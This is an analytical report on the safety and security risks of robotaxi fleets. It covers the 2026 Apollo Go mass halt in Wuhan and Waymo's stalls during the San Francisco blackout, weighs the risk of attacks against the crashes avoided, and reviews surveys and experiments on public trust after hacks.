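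The formula also overstates how often single-lane streets would be blocked. With *n* = 1, it gives P = 1 whenever *d* is above zero, so the Manhattan model closes every single-lane street, including those without a disabled car. It also doesn't account for drivers who squeeze past on the pavement or use the oncoming lane.

The model is too optimistic in other respects. It counts only complete barriers, but an ambulance can also get stuck in the queue behind a single stopped car. Vivek and colleagues ran separate simulations on a Manhattan-like grid and found that traffic slowed well before the barriers formed. They estimated that disruptive jams start at about five disabled cars per kilometre per lane.

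The model also has no towing, and stopped cars never start again. These assumptions are reasonable for the first few minutes but less so after an hour or two. How quickly the streets clear depends on whether the cars can drive away by themselves, and the two accidents differed greatly in this respect.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began to receive reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said that at least 100 had stopped, or about a tenth of the local fleet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 puts the number at 80 to 100 in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

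One of the passengers, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that his trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

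Lu told City News Service that lorries were speeding past on both sides (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). His video shows his calls for help on the car's rear screen repeatedly disconnecting. The doors worked, but he thought it too dangerous to get out. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. Baidu offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

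Another rider needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In a different car, a screen message said staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Someone answered within seconds, offered a refund and told the passenger to get out. Since some calls went through, the help lines were probably overloaded, at least in part, rather than completely cut off.

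Several drivers ran into the back of stopped robotaxis, but the police reported no injuries, which is better than one might expect when 100 cars stop in traffic, some of them on fast roads. The outcome might be different in fog or at rush hour. The outage caused severe congestion, but there are no reports that it cut off whole districts, which fits the model's prediction for so few cars. The greatest danger was to the people inside the cars and the drivers behind them, a risk the model doesn't include.

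Baidu has not published the cause of the halt. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with the backend and that the driving software had not failed. 凤凰网科技 also attributes the halt to a lost connection, which triggered the cars' safe stop. If so, an attacker could have caused the same halt by disabling the backend or the connection to it, without changing any software in the cars.

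The consequences for the industry lasted much longer than the outage. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. By the end of April, the Chinese authorities had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, barred all companies from adding cars to their fleets and ordered a review, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports. Baidu's shares fell 3.9%, more than its rivals' did.

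The review ended in late June, and some cities then resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. Residents of Wuhan saw Apollo Go cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers, but most of the fleet was still parked under covers on 9 July. At the beginning of August, customers could order rides again in three districts. These excluded the busy centre, and users in Caidian, one of the three, waited a long time without getting a car.

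A hacker who stopped 100 cars for one evening could therefore cost the operator months of income in one of its main markets and also delay its competitors. This means an extortionist could threaten the operator with more than the loss of one evening's fares.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months earlier, a fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark in large parts of the city. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog.

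Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 600 requests an hour and 900 arrive. After one hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join them will wait half an hour. The stopped cars also hold up traffic, which may lead to more requests. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That would be hard to do with a system that handles each car separately.

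The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's product director told city politicians the cars had coped well early in the blackout, but that their requests for help overloaded remote assistance towards evening. Outside experts had first suspected that the mobile network had failed. Waymo's explanation is more worrying in one respect, because it means the cars could not count on prompt help even with a working connection.

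The most detailed account is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with a state regulator. It includes three figures that Waymo disclosed:

- 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m.
- They had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, nearly two per car on average.
- In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to collect it.

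Some accounts of the blackout give the number of stoppages as the number of cars that stopped. For example, SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is more than Waymo had in the city.

The fire department recorded three cases in which a Waymo car obstructed its crews. One blocked traffic at the substation fire, and firefighters had to move it before more units could arrive. Another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven reports mention trams or buses that could not get past, including one held up for 41 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator of a "small number of instances" of obstruction. This matches the fire department's count, though SFMTA thinks the records miss many incidents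 because staff were too busy to write them down.

SFMTA also admits that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis. But dispatchers also had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

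A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but it still has to get its cars off the street. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., and the city received most of its reports after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks collected 62 cars. Waymo says emergency crews moved another two, while SFMTA counts at least four such incidents.

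If an attacker had disabled all 829 cars, more than 13 times as many would have needed collecting as in the blackout. Tow truck drivers told Axios that they had already worked for hours that weekend. The extra collections are the main reason a hack could be much worse than the blackout, even with the same number of cars.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. Waymo emphasised the exceptional scale of the outage. But it also said that the confirmation requests dated from the company's early days and that it was now adapting them to a larger fleet, which largely supports Koopman's view. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the situation was easy to foresee because power cuts are common in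 California.

Waymo has since updated its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively and says it can bring in more staff during major incidents. At a hearing in March 2026, it did not say how many staff it had added. It also would not commit to connecting its software to the city's warnings to avoid emergency scenes. From 1 July 2026, California law requires operators to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

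### The safe-stop dilemma

A self-driving car that cannot determine what to do lowers its own risk of a crash by stopping. Tandon and colleagues argue that this approach relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary car. Even one car stopped in the wrong place can be dangerous. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. If hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, they may block the streets for everybody, even though stopping is cautious for each car.

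Engineers cannot solve this by programming cars never to stop, because a car with a failed steering unit or blinded sensors should not continue through traffic. Zhu thinks cars should pull over whenever they can instead of stopping in their lane. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a safe stop needs a minimum standard. Smith would arguably call a car Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in a lane where a human driver would not while it waits for remote assistance.

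If cars stop whenever they lose their connection, an attacker can halt the fleet by cutting that connection, without taking control of the cars.

China has moved towards making self-driving cars less dependent on a network connection. A draft national standard completed on 16 June 2026 required an automated driving system to respond sensibly using its on-board computers when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. 凤凰网科技 interprets this to mean that Baidu must prove its cars can cope safely offline. China issued the standard on 30 July as GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, a system must also be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver,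 who would not stop in the middle of a ring road because a phone had lost its signal.

If cars can drive without a connection, an attacker can keep a hacked fleet moving by cutting it off from its operator. An operator that discovers a malicious update will want every car to stop at once, but with the connection cut, the command won't reach them. A car that has only lost its connection could finish the trip or find a place to park, but one that detects that someone has altered its driving software should stop as soon as possible, preferably under the control of a separate computer. This works only if the car can tell the two situations apart, which a skilled attacker would try to prevent.

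Sending people to the cars is slower but does not rely on the cars' software. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with permission. Waymo had about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. These ratios are not directly comparable because the jobs differ. However, a company staffed for ordinary days will always be short of people when its whole fleet needs help. Keeping enough staff for such an emergency would remove much of the saving from having no drivers.

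Some remedies also give attackers new opportunities. Chongqing's law, in force since November 2026, explicitly allows a safety officer to take over a vehicle remotely. That could clear a blocked road quickly, but as with Tesla's remote driving, an attacker could use a stolen login to take control. San Francisco's firefighters can drive a stranded Waymo car away after the company releases it to them, but the company might be unable to release cars during an attack. A release that worked without the company would be faster, but it would need strong protection against thieves.

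Operators can also limit how many cars fail together. Vivek and colleagues calculate that if 20 separate networks each served 5% of a city's connected cars, a hack of one network would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the road network. Separate networks would help against a failed connection or a captured server, but would do little against a flaw in software that all the cars share or a stolen signing key that every car accepts. To limit the damage from those, the operator would also have to keep some cars on an older version or use different keys for different groups, which makes the fleet more expensive to maintain and can leave known flaws unfixed for longer.

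SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. It worries most about an earthquake, which could cut power and communications while fire engines and fleeing residents need the same roads. An attacker could time a hack for such a moment. A plan that works without the company's servers, hotline and mobile connection would be useful in both an earthquake and an attack.

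## How likely is a serious attack, and how does the risk compare with the crashes avoided?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a serious attack on driverless cars, because there has been no confirmed case. The number of crashes the cars avoid is much easier to estimate. That estimate makes it possible to calculate how bad an attack would have to be, at a given probability, to cancel the benefit.

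### Attacks on record

In January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group knew of no recorded attack aimed directly at a vehicle's onboard AI. It added that such an attack would be hard to prove or trace to anyone because the systems are so complex. An attack could conceivably have been mistaken for an ordinary malfunction. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no publicly confirmed malicious takeover of a driverless vehicle.

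Attackers have been active in the rest of the industry. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) puts the number of publicly reported attacks on connected vehicles and related businesses at 494 in 2025, and suggests that most incidents never became public. About 67% of the attacks targeted cloud servers or telematics, the systems through which vehicles exchange data with a company.

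Most of the known attackers seem to want money. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Cyberattacks on automobile manufacturers, taxi fleets, and logistics providers* (2026) describes the costliest case, a 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover with ransomware, which locks a company's data until the company pays. Production stopped for five weeks, about 5,000 British organisations were affected, and the carmaker had to borrow $4.69 billion. Kaspersky sells vehicle security, but S&P Global, which sells market analysis, also treats the case as a sign of industry-wide weakness in *From connected cars to fragile factories*. The reported damage was to factories and suppliers, not to cars on the road.

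Other criminals steal data or the cars themselves. Intruders used a contractor's platform to take personal data from Stellantis, which owns several car brands. Kaspersky ICS CERT also mentions thieves who got into a car's CAN bus through a headlight and then reached the engine starter.

Espionage is the least publicly documented kind of attack, partly because the stolen data is hard to distinguish from the data that cars routinely send to their makers, as the NIS Cooperation Group points out.

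Two attacks in early 2026 are more relevant because they left drivers unable to use their cars. In January, an attack disrupted Delta, a Russian company that provides alarms for homes, businesses and vehicles. The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* reports complaints that car alarms would not switch off and doors would not unlock. The newspaper Kommersant also reported engines shutting down while cars were moving, which The Record could not verify. If true, this is the most dangerous known effect of a real attack on connected cars. Delta blamed an unnamed "hostile foreign state", but the attackers' identity and motive remain unknown. Levi (2026), who works for Upstream, another seller of vehicle security, writes in *Control Plane Under Attack* that security teams often rehearse this kind of failure but have rarely seen it on a wide scale.

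In March, hackers attacked Intoxalock, a US company whose breathalysers prevent convicted drink-drivers from starting their cars unless they pass a test. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reports that thousands could not drive. About 150,000 people use the devices daily, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck*, but only some were stranded.

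Intoxalock's servers went down during the attack on the company, and devices that could not reach them kept car engines from starting. The attackers did not need to send a command to any car. Robotaxis that stop when they lose contact with their operator's servers would have the same weakness.

### Arguments about the odds

Many who say the danger is growing sell protection against it. *Beyond the Vehicle*, by the vehicle-security company VicOne, predicts that as fleets become more centralised, one compromised management system could disrupt operations on a large scale. Kaspersky ICS CERT considers it "only a matter of time" before attacks on vehicles' computers become commonplace. It gives an example that has little to do with self-driving. Taxi, leasing and car-sharing companies install modules that can stop a car remotely if someone fails to pay, and an intruder who controlled these modules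 could immobilise a fleet for ransom or as political sabotage.

Louay Abdelkader of QNX, the software supplier, told Hong that AI lets attackers find flaws, automate attacks and write working exploits much faster than before. He also has a product to sell, but the argument is sound. The attack on the Tesla gateway took two specialists about four months, and the main thing it required was their expertise. If AI does most of that work, many more people can attempt similar attacks.

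Researchers and government bodies, as well as vendors, have issued warnings. Zhi-Li Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, led a government-funded project on the security of automated vehicles. In CCAT's *Researchers urge ‘digital guardrails’ to protect automated vehicles from cyberattacks*, Zhang contrasts a hacked computer, which may cost its owner money, with a hacked vehicle, which can be "a life-or-death problem". Zhang is describing how serious an attack could be, and does not estimate how likely one is. The NIS Cooperation Group doubts that the companies applying the type-approval rules have the resources to stop government-backed attackers.

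The best reason to expect few deliberate crashes is that attackers wouldn't profit from them. A ransomware gang can earn money by stopping a factory or a fleet, whereas killing passengers would bring a murder investigation and no obvious income. Kaspersky ICS CERT's examples support this, since the criminals in them mostly want ransoms, personal data, cargo or cars. But this reasoning hardly applies to terrorists or a state at war, who may want the harm itself. Their main deterrents are the cost of an attack and the fear of retaliation, and AI reduces that cost.

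Companies that run the cars have more faith in their defences. At the Senate hearing where Waymo's safety chief testified in February 2026, Tesla's Lars Moravy said that the driving controls sit in a central layer "that cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism. He added that Tesla takes part in hacking events and pays people to try to get in. Such events make the cars harder to attack, but at one of them Berard and Dehors reached a Model 3's CAN buses, which casts doubt on Moravy's "cannot".

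Carmakers can also use AI to search their code for flaws before release, and they have source code and test vehicles that attackers usually lack. But a carmaker has to find and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one usable chain of them. Zhang's team also worked on detecting attacks with roadside sensors, which detect vehicles that behave oddly. This method still works when a hacked car reports that nothing is wrong. However, few roads have such sensors, and a warning helps only if someone can act on it in time.

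Attackers therefore seem much more likely to halt a fleet than to use it to attack people, since halting it is also easier. None of these arguments gives a yearly probability for either outcome.

### How many crashes do the cars avoid?

Waymo publishes its crash record next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

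| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 3.10 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The first row shows a reduction of 82%, and the second shows one of about 95%. Over the whole distance, the differences come to 841 fewer crashes with injuries, 55 of them serious or fatal.

A separate post by Waymo puts the current distance at more than 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year. Multiplying by the differences gives

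208 × 3.10 ≈ 645 injury crashes avoided a year

208 × 0.20 ≈ 42 serious ones avoided a year

Recent results roughly agree. An earlier edition of Waymo's data page listed 544 fewer injury crashes and 35 fewer serious ones. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* gives the distance covered by that edition as 170.7 million miles, through December 2025. The first half of 2026 therefore added about 297 avoided injury crashes and 20 avoided serious ones, which would be 594 and 40 in a full year.

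These figures are numbers of crashes. Waymo cannot count the people injured, because the federal reports it relies on record only the worst injury in each crash. The number of people spared injury is probably somewhat higher, since one crash can injure several.

The human figure is also partly an estimate. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, according to the US road safety regulator, so Waymo raised the benchmark to allow for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and the yearly benefit would be about 390 injury crashes avoided instead of 645. The benchmark for serious crashes has no such correction, so the figure of 42 may be too low.

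Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data and others have checked its record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* is a study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. It found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction for crashes of all kinds was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

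The comparison covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven too little on motorways for a comparison there. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. The figures therefore apply to Waymo's present service, and another company's robotaxis could be much worse.

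### How large would an attack have to be?

Suppose driverless cars avoid *B* crashes a year, and a serious attack has a probability *p* of happening in any year. An attack that causes *H* crashes then costs *pH* crashes a year on average. The two cancel when

*H* = *B*/*p*

If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, or one attack a decade on average, the attack would have to undo ten years of benefit, and if the chance is 1%, a hundred years. The last two rows of the table show the totals divided by 3,000 cars, the fleet size Waymo gave earlier in 2026.

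| | Any injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided in a year | 645 | 42 |
| Break-even attack at yearly odds of 10% | 6,450 crashes | 420 crashes |
| Break-even attack at yearly odds of 1% | 64,500 crashes | 4,200 crashes |
| Per car at 10% | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| Per car at 1% | 21.5 | 1.4 |

For injuries of any kind, it looks very hard for the risk of an attack to cancel the benefit of the crashes avoided. If the chance of an attack were 1%, every car in the fleet would have to injure people in more than 21 separate crashes to do so, and most cars would be too damaged to drive long before that.

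The column for serious injuries is less reassuring, and it is probably the better guide, because someone who hacks cars to hurt people will try to hurt them badly. At yearly odds of 10%, an attack would cancel the benefit if one car in seven caused a serious crash. That would still be far larger than any attack on record, but it isn't physically impossible. If every car caused one such crash, yearly odds of only 1.4% would be enough to cancel the benefit.

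If an attack on a few dozen cars caused thirty serious crashes, it would be a catastrophe for the victims and the company, but the fleet avoids more serious crashes than that in a year. Such an attack would have to happen more than once a year to cancel the benefit. A mass halt like the one in Wuhan, which caused no reported injuries, would barely change this comparison, although it might cause harm by delaying ambulances.

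A larger fleet does not by itself change how the risk compares with the crashes avoided. A fleet ten times as large would avoid about ten times as many crashes, and a hacker who controlled all of it could also cause about ten times as many. The comparison would worsen if a serious attack were more likely on a larger fleet, which is plausible because a larger fleet is a more attractive target. It would also worsen if several companies shared the same software, since one flaw could then affect all their cars.

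### Can the sum be trusted?

The least well-supported number is *p*, and the values of 1% and 10% are only illustrations. Past experience can't settle it, because even if the true odds were 40% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of six years passing without an attack. That calculation also assumes constant odds, whereas attackers choose when to strike. Someone unsure of *p* should use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is, rather than the most likely value. For example, a person who is 90% confident that the odds are 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that they are 10%, should use about 1.1%, nearly all of which comes from the pessimistic possibility.

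The comparison should include only the additional hacking risk from removing the driver, because the alternative to a robotaxi is often another connected car, which hackers can also attack, as they did the Jeep. Nobody has measured this additional risk, but it must be smaller than the whole risk of hacking, which makes the comparison more favourable to self-driving cars.

Crashes caused by an attack would do more harm because they would happen all at once. The 42 avoided crashes are spread over a year and several cities, and hospitals can treat that many extra patients without much trouble. If 420 serious crashes happened in one evening, ambulances and operating theatres would run short, and people would die who would have survived on an ordinary day. Many people would also accept a somewhat higher average toll to rule out a disaster, for the same reason that they buy insurance.

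Intent may also matter. A deliberate attack frightens people far from the scene and may encourage imitators, and many people hold that a company does its passengers a particular wrong if it leaves them exposed to an enemy. However, one can argue that an injury is equally bad for the victim whether a hacker or a tired driver caused it, and that policy should simply minimise injuries. If a deliberate crash counts ten times as much as an accidental one, the break-even attack at 10% falls from 420 serious crashes to 42, which a hack of a small part of the fleet might cause. At 1%, it falls to 420.

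The conclusion depends on both the odds and the weight. If the odds are 1% or less, the present benefit outweighs the risk even with the tenfold weight, unless an attack causes serious injuries on the scale of hundreds of crashes. If the odds are 10%, with the same weight, the benefit and the risk are close. Since nobody knows the odds, measures that limit how many cars one intruder can reach are especially valuable, because they reduce the worst possible *H* whatever *p* is.

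Kara Kockelman, a professor of transport engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, reaches a similar judgement without a calculation. She told Taiwan's Central News Agency in September 2026 that hacking is the biggest risk of driverless cars, but that they are still generally safer than human drivers. She thinks they could be five or even ten times as safe with good support. Waymo's injury figures correspond to a factor of about 5.6, near the lower end of her range.

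She described the danger of malware that forces vehicles to pause until someone fixes the problem, which is also the most likely kind of attack, based on the evidence. She expects people to get used to driverless cars as they got used to lifts without operators, which frightened many passengers a century ago. The comparison is fair for accidents but works less well for hacking, because nobody then could have stopped every lift in a city from a distance.

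## What does the public think about hacking, and would one attack end its trust?

Most Americans say hacking worries them when a pollster raises it, but few bring it up themselves. In simulated attacks, people's trust falls at once. Nobody knows how long trust would stay low after a real attack, because there has been no publicly confirmed takeover of a driverless vehicle. Judging by other incidents, an attack could shut down a robotaxi service long before its passengers chose to stop using it.

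### Trust in the car, the company and the regulator

*Perception and Trust in Autonomous Vehicles Post Cyber Security Incidents* (Gorine and Khan, 2024) quotes a definition of trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A robotaxi passenger may trust the technology to notice a cyclist, the company to guard its servers and admit a break-in, and the regulator to step in if the company does neither. A hack might not damage trust in all three equally. If a company reports and repairs a flaw within a day, people might trust the car less but the company more.

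Most surveys measure only attitudes to the car itself. In the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, only 24.7% said they would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). AAA, the American motoring organisation, polled 888 adults in January 2025 and found that 61% were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust one (My Central Oregon, *AAA*). *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation, 2026) reports that drivers' comfort with robotaxis declined over those years.

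In July and August 2017, the consulting firm AlixPartners asked 1,567 American drivers whom they trusted most to protect a self-driving car from hacking. According to Automotive Fleet's *Malfunction Fears May Haunt Self-Driving Cars* (2017), 62% chose technology companies, 8% chose carmakers and 1% chose ride-hailing companies such as Uber. These answers are nine years old and reflect reputation more than evidence. They are also hard to apply to Waymo, which belongs to a technology company and runs a ride-hailing service.

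Surveys about regulators mostly show what people want from them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars*, 87% of US adults wanted driverless vehicles tested to a higher standard than ordinary ones. More were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating the cars (55%) than that it would go too far (43%). In a YouGov poll of Americans, 85% supported special safety tests. But people can favour strict tests because they trust the regulator or because they distrust the companies, so we can't tell from these answers how many would believe a regulator who said a car was secure.

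### What people say and what they do

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, though survey estimates vary. The Transportation Heartbeat survey put the figure at 7% of US adults in February 2026. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports 5%, from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults that same month. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) reports that Gallup had already found 10% in October 2025. The share of people who have ever had a ride could hardly have halved in four months, so the surveys must differ in method, or some people may be counting cars that only assist a driver.

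In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. A ride may well reassure people, but those who were already comfortable are also more likely to take one, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. Kothari found, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, that people accept the cars more readily in cities where Waymo operates, but Waymo chose those cities, and people there may have been more accepting before it arrived.

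People can also distrust how driverless cars drive and still see advantages in them. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. But 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft rides with a driver.

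In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 people, reported in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 42% said they would refuse a robotaxi even if it were completely safe, and another 22% ruled one out entirely. Proof of perfect security would presumably not persuade these people.

A robotaxi company can do well without the people who say they would not ride. *Autonomous vehicles*, from the market research firm GWI, cites an estimate of 1.3 million robotaxi rides a month in 2025. Kelley Blue Book notes that 53% of drivers in AAA's January 2025 poll said they would not choose to ride in one. The number of rides after an attack would depend more on how existing customers reacted than on the opinion of people who never intended to ride.

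### Why the answer depends on the question

University of Michigan researchers, AlixPartners and Pew all asked Americans directly about hacking. Automotive Fleet covered the Michigan survey in *Americans Worry About Vehicle Hacking* (2017). GWI instead asked people what their biggest concern was. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' attitudes toward driverless vehicles*, people who did not want to ride in one explained why in their own words.

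| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2017 | More than 500 Americans | How concerned are you that hackers could cause crashes or disable many self-driving cars? | 76–88% at least slightly concerned |
| AlixPartners, 2017 | 1,567 US drivers | Are you concerned about self-driving cars being hacked and taken over? | 77% concerned |
| Pew, 2021 | US adults | Would the cars be easily hacked in ways that endanger safety? | 76% "definitely" or "probably" |
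| GWI, 2025 | Sample not stated | What is your biggest concern? | 9% cybersecurity |
| Pew, 2017 | US adults unwilling to ride | Why would you not ride? | 2% mentioned hacking |

(The questions are paraphrased.)

Respondents to the AlixPartners survey could report more than one concern, and 84% were also concerned about software malfunctions and 80% about hardware failures. GWI asked respondents to choose their biggest concern, and 36% chose safety and reliability.

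The results also depend on how concerned people must be to be counted. Michigan's figures include people who were only slightly concerned, while just over 40% were very or extremely concerned. Morning Consult (2018) found that 67% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about cyber threats to driverless cars.

Asking people directly about hacking can also suggest the worry to them, and some then answer based on their general opinion of driverless cars. Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in 2021, according to eMarketer's *Attitudes Toward the Widespread Use of Driverless Cars According to US Adults* (2022). Of those who thought driverless cars were a bad idea for society, 37% said the cars would definitely be easy to hack, compared with 14% of those who thought they were a good idea. It seems unlikely that the two groups differ that much in what they know about computer security.

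But the low figures probably understate the worry about hacking. In Pew's 2017 survey, 42% of those unwilling to ride in a driverless car said they distrusted the technology or didn't want to give control to a machine, which could include a fear that someone else might take control of it. GWI's "safety and reliability" category could also include crashes caused by hackers.

Still, few people give hacking as their reason for not wanting to ride in a self-driving car. The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey* reports that 56% of the 4,135 adults surveyed in 2017 were unwilling to ride in one. The 2% of that group who cited hacking amount to about 46 people, or roughly 1% of everyone surveyed.

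About a third of the Michigan respondents were at least somewhat concerned that someone could hack even a conventional vehicle to cause a crash, disable it, commit terrorism or steal data. Michael Sivak, one of the researchers, said the concern was greater for self-driving cars and greatest for those without driver controls.

### Simulated attacks

Phil Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University, has made the boldest prediction about a real attack. *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, an announcement of a talk by Morgan from the Australian university UNSW, summarises research in Britain and Japan and early evidence from Australia. It says that if a self-driving car were hacked today, "the majority of people tested would never get in one again". Morgan himself says only that "a lot of people" would stay away.

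The research used videos and driving simulations. UNSW doesn't report the number of participants, any percentages, or how many would have refused to ride before the hack. Without that last figure, a majority refusing afterwards doesn't show how many people changed their minds because of the hack, since most might have refused anyway. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars even without an attack. UNSW suggests the damage might last, citing a paper that was still under review.

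Morgan's team has also studied what a company can do about a loss of trust, which is more useful for an operator to know than whether trust falls at all. *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, by Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, examines how a company's readiness for an attack and its response to one affect trust and blame in Britain and Japan.

A study at Coventry University gives full figures. Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, put 50 people in the passenger seat of a driving simulator for three rides through a virtual Coventry, each lasting 10 to 12 minutes. One ride was normal. On another, the car changed its route without telling the passenger. On the remaining ride, the car's tablet froze and displayed a demand for money to resume the trip. The researchers varied the order and gave participants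 a questionnaire after each ride. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 5:

| | Normal ride | Route change | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust in the system | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Confidence in data protection | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Sense of risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Trust fell by 0.63 points after the route change. It was only another 0.17 lower after the ransom demand, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Alam and colleagues infer that after even a slight violation of trust, a more severe attack does little further damage in the short term. Willingness to use the service kept falling, but it started just below the middle of the scale, meaning the average participant was undecided even after a ride on which nothing went wrong.

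Nobody told the passengers that the route change was an attack, so they may have reacted as they would to a navigation error. The study also had no ride with an ordinary malfunction for comparison, so it cannot show that hacking damages trust more than a malfunction does.

The sample was also unusual, in that 68% of participants were men, 62% were aged 21 to 30 and 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate. American surveys find that younger and more educated people are more comfortable with driverless cars, so a typical group might have started with less trust. Participants answered minutes after the ride, had heard no explanation from a company and did not need the car to get anywhere the next day.

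An earlier Coventry experiment recorded what people did as well as what they said. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) tested 38 drivers on standby in a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers faced a ransomware message and a silent screen failure that hid the turn signals. Trust fell after the failures, and the drivers took control more often after the ransomware. They also steered less steadily than the automated system had. A robotaxi passenger cannot take over, so one who lost trust might instead call for help or try to get out.

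Gorine and Khan surveyed 151 people and interviewed experts. Trust after an incident depended mainly on how safe people thought the technology was, how severe and frequent the attacks were, and the company's security record. Government regulation had less influence. These are opinions about hypothetical incidents, but they suggest that a first attack on a company with a good record would damage trust less than a third attack on a careless one.

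### After real incidents

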